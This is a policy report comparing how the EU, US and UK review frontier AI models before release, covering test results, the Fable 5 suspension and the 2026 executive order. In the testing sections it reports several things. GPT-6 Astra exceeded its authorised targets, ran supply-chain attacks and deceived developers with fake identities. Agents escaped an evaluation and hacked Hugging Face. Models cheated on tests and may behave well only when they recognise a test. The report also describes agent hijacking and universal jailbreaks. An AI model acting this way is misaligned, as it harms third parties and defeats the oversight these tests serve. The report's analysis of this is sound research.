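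Before selling a high-risk system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the company does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside certifier, called a notified body, must approve some biometric systems and many products that already needed certification before they contained AI.

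A firm that makes a program for ranking CVs can therefore assess the program itself, while a firm that makes one for reading X-rays will usually need a certificate from an outside body. If that body refuses, the second firm cannot lawfully sell its program. Both firms need a new assessment if they substantially change their systems.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

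### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act imposes different duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

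The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can show that it obeys the law by signing the Code and using it, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to that chapter must examine at least four risks, and they are close to the ones that the Chinese standard leaves untested:

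- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer first defines how much of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is within those limits. It has promised not to go ahead if the risk exceeds them. The Code does not set numerical pass marks like those in China, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could reach different decisions from the same test results.

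The developer records all this in a model report, describing the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must submit the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version, so a model could be in use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evidence.

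The Code also calls for an evaluation by qualified independent outsiders, with two exceptions. One lets a developer skip the evaluation for a given risk if the new model is at least as safe on that risk as a model that has already been through the process. This saves work when a company releases a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have tested. But if those evaluators missed a problem, there may be no second outside review to catch it.

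The other exception applies when a developer has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then release the model without an outside evaluation, but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Few groups can do these evaluations, so the exception could matter a lot. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which raises the same doubts about independence as OpenAI's choice of its assessors.

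### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluations and appoint independent experts. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), it can also require access to source code, model weights and internal systems, and developers must remove technical obstacles to an evaluation. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

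The Commission does not have to approve the model report, and a developer can release the model while officials are still reading it. Officials might learn of a dangerous model early, from the developer's notification, and press the company to hold it back. The threat of a large fine would give them some influence. But the Commission's formal powers mostly apply once a model is available, which may be too late if people have already downloaded its weights.

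A chatbot that answers questions about Chinese history exactly as the censors wish, but can also find unknown flaws in hospital software, could fully meet China's published standard without anyone measuring the second ability. In Europe, a signatory would have to measure that ability, and an outsider would usually have to check. The developer could still conclude that its safeguards were good enough and release the chatbot the same day. Chinese reviewers who disliked the chatbot's answers could block its launch until the developer changed them, while a Commission that disliked the developer's reasoning would have to investigate and persuade or punish the company after release.

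Neither arrangement fully separates the tester from the developer. Chinese officials test the service themselves, or have someone do it for them, but only after the company has assessed it. The EU relies even more on the company's own assessment, for dangers that are much harder to test. Even an honest developer might report a false result if a model behaves well only during tests. Salvador raises this worry, and Mills points to research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic that supports it.

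Australia may also require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models, but Parliament had not passed the law when Mills wrote on 11 November 2026.

### Delay, entry and safety

The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. Companies filed 133 of the services in September and October. These are not counts of models or companies, as explained in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

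At the end of 2024, the totals were only 302 services and 105 apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The CAC accepted about 20 services a month that year and about 66 a month in the autumn of 2026. The review has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots, but it can still delay each one. If the unofficial estimate of a three-to-six-month wait is right and the pace is steady, about 200 to 400 services are in the queue at any time.

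One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for riskier models. In August 2024, the CAC's head promised to lower companies' costs. Bit Wise also suggested that companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad while they waited. Either would hide some of the harm from delay, because the service would be on the market but Chinese consumers would get it later.

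The evidence on small firms is mixed. A start-up that trains its own model needs at least 2,000 test questions and a list of 10,000 keywords that it updates every week, just as Alibaba does, but it has fewer customers to pay for them. It can avoid most of that work by building on a filed model. The number of registered apps grew ninefold between the end of 2024 and October 2026, while the number of filed services grew about fourfold. Small firms may therefore find it easier to enter the market as customers of the large developers than as their rivals. The EU's computing threshold exempts most small developers from the duties on systemic risk, although the high-risk rules will apply to many of them.

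It is harder to tell whether the Chinese review makes anyone safer. The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones, and a company that fails can keep trying. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had filed successfully. The other 55 percent had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Even a true failure rate would show only how often officials objected. To learn whether the review prevents harm, researchers would need to know how the services answered before officials asked for changes, and how much damage those answers would have caused.

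In the European Union, the duties for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect, and by early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four months. It may have used those powers little so far, but a developer that expects an investigation may test more carefully even if none takes place.

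## What government testers examine before a release: the American and British institutes

Europe's rules rely on outsiders who can determine whether a model is dangerous. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, both government bodies, have done most of this work so far. Both test models before release with the developer's permission, and neither can stop a release.

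### The agreements

Both institutes date from 2023. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and to share research and access, according to UK AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By the end of the year, the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

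The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day and had expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

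The American agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from elsewhere in the government take part. A weapons scientist could therefore compare a model's answers with secrets that the developer may not see. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in November 2026 that private testers cannot replace government ones, partly because they lack security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

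### Access and the choice of risks

A review begins when the developer gives the testers a version of the model, sometimes an early checkpoint. Developers often reduce or remove its safeguards first, because a model's refusal to help with a break-in does not show whether it could have helped. Testers need to know both whether the model refuses and what it can do, since an attacker may find a way past the refusal.

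CAISI chooses to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. UK AISI covers these and also studies how well models persuade people and whether they would sabotage the work their users give them. Most of these are external harms. Neither institute has to decide whether a model is useful.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation usually starts with small, separate problems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. In a typical task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a program to reach hidden text. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. A later comparison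 put it at 68.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent. Since Mythos Preview's own score changed by more than four points, a gap of a few points between two models may not mean much.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, the testers gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It completed the full attack in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

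GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts. In May, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That checkpoint was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as a simulation of an industrial control system.

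UK AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with modern defences and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, it announced that two had. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

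| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
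| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

### What a score can establish

A success shows that a model can do at least this much under the test's conditions, but a failure shows less about what it can't do. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. Results also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget.

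Ten attempts are also few enough that the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 27 percent of the time, and six or more about 26 percent. However, the later checkpoint's success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

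A score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to respond to an alert, and a mistake in its router setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, so somebody has to read the records of its actions.

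Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether to release the model. UK AISI reported the Mythos Preview results without a pass mark. To make a decision from those results, someone would have to estimate how well the safeguards will hold, how many attackers will try to get past them, how well real networks are defended, and how much the model would help defenders find and repair weaknesses. In the rule for blocking a release, the tests help estimate *p*, the probability that the system is dangerous, but are much less useful for estimating the harm *H* or the lost benefit *B*.

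The scores are more directly useful for judging what a delay would achieve. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Blocking a closed model may therefore allow about half a year for repairs, and that period seems to be getting shorter.

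### Testing the safeguards

In a safeguard evaluation, the testers try to get past the protections that the public version will have. CAISI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought that other protections made them impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they had logged in to.

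A developer can repair a flaw of this kind once it knows the details, but it is harder to show that no other flaw remains. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Developers may therefore learn more from a safeguard evaluation about how much work an attack would take than about whether one is possible.

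### Watching a model work alone

Even without an attacker, a model that works alone for hours may cause harm by doing things its user never asked for. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before OpenAI released it. The testers gave the model a simulated security exercise, without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, and specified which systems it could attack.

Astra went beyond those systems in 29.2 percent of runs and completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the testers rewrote the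 instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, it still occasionally attacked others. It often asked permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

OpenAI, by contrast, found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol when it ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. It also reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never had, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests put the models in different situations. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect, while UK AISI found it more than four times as likely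 to complete an attack that nobody had requested. This is strong evidence that an outside tester can find things a developer's own tests miss.

UK AISI says that knowing about earlier incidents helps testers assess how a model behaves, but that nobody yet knows how to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### Who learns the results

The testers report to the developer, which can fix problems before the release. The developer may also summarize their findings in a system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model. OpenAI included UK AISI's findings in Astra's system card but left them out of the launch announcement, according to Socket, a security company. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, after the release.

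CAISI's results are harder to find. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared on UK AISI's site in July. Transformer also found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not credit or publish, so the cards are only a rough guide to how much each institute contributes.

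### Time and money

Testers often have little time with a finished model. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the product worked, but attacked it only after release. The American order of June 2026 would give the government up to 30 days with a new model. UK AISI needed five months to build one test, Zero Energy, so testers must have difficult tests ready before a model arrives. They may also have to start again if the developer sends a better checkpoint, as the two Mythos Preview results from April and May suggest.

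CAISI also has little money. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives its budget as $15 million and calls this too little to assess models reliably and systematically. According to Transformer, $10 million of that comes from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year loan. The Associated Press, in a report of 8 November published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, counts only the $10 million allocation. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. They use different figures for CAISI's budget, and both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

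Computing is a small part of the cost. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the typical price. It costs more to hire people who can design such a network, run the tests safely and understand the results, and developers want to hire them too. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. A bill before the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the chamber's rules currently allow. Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year.

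CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI, whose newest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

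### Models in use before release

The American agreements provide for tests before a model becomes public, but the developer's staff may use it long before then. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, so a review just before release would have come too late to stop them. UK AISI has begun to examine this earlier stage by trying to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents.

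Earlier testing would help, but tests can also cause harm. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. UK AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet without authorisation. UK AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

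The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. More realistic tests like this are more informative, but they also need stronger containment. According to OpenAI, the testers had named the systems the agents could attack but had not explained what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI later tightened the security of its evaluations.

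### When a model recognises a test

As Salvador warned, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits its alignment evaluations of Astra. UK AISI considers it the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. In a separate experiment, UK AISI placed an agent in a closed test environment, and the agent worked out which organisation was running it despite the testers' precautions.

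If a model recognises a share *s* of its tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *q* in the rest, testers will observe a rate of only (1 − *s*)*q*. If Astra had recognised half of its runs and behaved well in them, the observed 29.2 percent would mean a true rate of about 58 percent. The observed rate could also be too high, since a model might attack more freely when it has concluded that the targets are not real. UK AISI therefore says only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

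Testers cannot easily measure how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without mentioning it. They can make their simulations more realistic or compare them with records of ordinary use. UK AISI has also tried ten methods for detecting whether a model is deliberately performing badly. Developers still have good reason to investigate a bad result, but until such methods are reliable, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

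### Who can turn the testers away

Sexton's main complaint is that developers can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever they like. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

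Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not singled out his institute, since nobody outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He credited "trusted relationships" with the developers for the institute's access to the most important new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The Trump administration withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

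De Zoete's reply has some force. UK AISI published its unflattering Astra results in September and still reported on another OpenAI model in December, so criticizing the company had not ended its access. Cooperation may also give testers things that would be hard to secure by law, such as a quick answer from the engineer who built a safeguard. But trust between the institute and a developer did not protect its access when the American government objected. A British law requiring access might not fully solve this either, because a company could keep a model out of Britain, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

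### Has a finding changed a release?

It is hard to find a published case in which either institute's findings stopped or delayed a release. In some cases, the findings seem to have improved a product. OpenAI presents the ChatGPT Agent work as an example of finding and fixing flaws, although that product was already on sale. It also says it checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

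Astra is a less clear case. OpenAI released the model despite UK AISI's findings, with safeguards designed to block the behaviour. UK AISI said that monitoring might also be necessary. OpenAI announced that it was monitoring its models widely for misbehaviour, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

The American government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but only after another company had reported a jailbreak to officials, according to Sexton. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the test results influenced the decision.

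A developer that postponed a launch after a private warning would have little reason to announce it, so there may be cases that outsiders have not heard about. Testers may also achieve most when a developer fixes a flaw in time to launch on schedule.

Published findings can protect people even if the developer changes nothing. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It advised them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair or monitor. A hospital with enough staff and money can follow that advice whatever OpenAI decides about its next model.

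## The American federal release review of 2026

The Trump administration began by removing federal rules on AI. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded the 2023 order that had made developers report their safety tests. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine new models early. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary forced two models off the market.

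The change followed Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic shared it with selected partners in April but did not release it to the public, according to The Information. By 5 May, the New York Times had reported that the White House was considering a review that would give officials "first access" to such models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that it could not see what legal authority would let the president require this. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but as De Mooy points out, it cannot impose new duties on companies unless Congress has already granted the power. The foundation suggested that developers volunteer their models for testing by CAISI, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then pay to help local governments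 and others prepare.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of a first draft of the executive order hours before it was scheduled. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the version Trump signed on 2 June gives it up to 30, according to TechTarget.

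### What the order provides

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge. The Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The agencies had 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also crossed the cyberattack threshold.

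The other was a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can ask officials whether a model in development is covered, give them access to it for up to 30 days, and choose with them which outside organizations should have it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as coming before public release. Those partners might then have the model for weeks before the public does, and the order doesn't limit how long.

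The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause does not ban such requirements, and another leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so an agency that already had a way to restrict a model could still use it. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials asked to keep a model for a 31st day, the developer could refuse, but it could not sue them for breaking the order.

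Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. The agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. They must also form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These measures would make a delay before release more useful. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the agencies will pay for the work.

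Congressman Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models under the order. Some lawyers thought it would be stronger than it looked. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form, with mandatory implications, and TechTarget warned that participation might become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

### Fable 5: suspension under export law

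Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped it attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. The order applied anywhere in the world, and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short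 notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get them.

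Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of both powers new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. Lutnick also applied the second rule to the whole world, although it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia.

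Export law is also a poor fit for a release review. A licence requirement for foreigners does not stop an American criminal from using a system. The requirement removed Fable from the American market only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked passports could have kept selling to Americans.

### What the officials knew

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with officials himself.

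Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

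Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested the finding on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models.

If that is right, blocking Fable prevented very little harm from this technique. In the rule for blocking a release, *H* should include only the harm that attackers could not do with another model they already have. When *H* is close to zero, a block is not justified even if the technique almost certainly works.

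The officials may also have worried more broadly that a narrow way around the safeguards might mean someone would soon find a universal one, which would give attackers the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But that worry called for a test of the safeguards, and the order to suspend came first. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On this evidence the suspension looks like a false block, although most of it comes from Anthropic, and CAISI has not published its own evidence.

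### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days.

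By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, help from its staff with the tests, and computing power.

Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to address the stated concern, which was access by foreign nationals. The new classifier made one kind of misuse harder for all users, including foreign nationals, who could use the model again.

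Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order without waiting for a court to rule on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls within weeks, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

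### GPT-5.6: delay by request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, and gave its three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and people who defend networks.

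CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. A White House official denied any clearance, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

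Both accounts can be true. OpenAI mentioned a request but no legal order, so it could have refused. But it had just seen the Commerce Department use export law against its main rival, and a request from the same government must have been hard to refuse.

OpenAI also had its own reason for caution. In the same announcement, it said that it was releasing the models in phases partly because its tests could not capture every way people might misuse them. Without the government's request, it might therefore have held a shorter preview, but its complaint about the process suggests that it would not have chosen this one.

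GPT-5.6 is better evidence of a gate than Fable 5, because its wider release waited for officials to test it. The government also had early access to Fable 5, but that did not prevent the launch. According to Sexton, the suspension came from officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations.

### The framework of August

Neither release went through the framework Trump had ordered, because the agencies had until 1 August to finish it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies met the deadline. The tests are voluntary and cover only cyberattacks. The administration has kept the rest secret, including the benchmark, the threshold and the framework itself.

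De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some of its tests secret, since an attacker could learn from them, but she objects to keeping the review procedure secret as well. The government has long published how strong an encryption product must be before its maker needs an export licence, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. In August she asked five questions that any developer, customer or member of Congress should be able to answer, but the order's text does little to answer them.

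| De Mooy's question | What the order provides |
| --- | --- |
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; nothing on extensions or on what follows |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | The developer and the government choose together; no criteria |
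| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No appeal, and no rights enforceable in court |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish anything |

De Mooy would let a developer release its model when the review deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. American drug companies were under a similar rule from 1938 to 1962. She would also require written reasons for every decision and a way to appeal to a different authority.

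Who gets early access affects competition as well as safety. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organizations with access and says there are no published criteria for joining them. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its systems, or work faster, weeks before a competitor without it. Smaller firms and academic researchers are the least likely to have someone in Washington who can get them access.

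The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find a problem. The NSA would also hold sensitive details about several companies' best models in one place, which could attract thieves. The framework does little about models still inside a company, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack, beyond letting developers consult officials about them.

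### Does the United States already have an approval regime?

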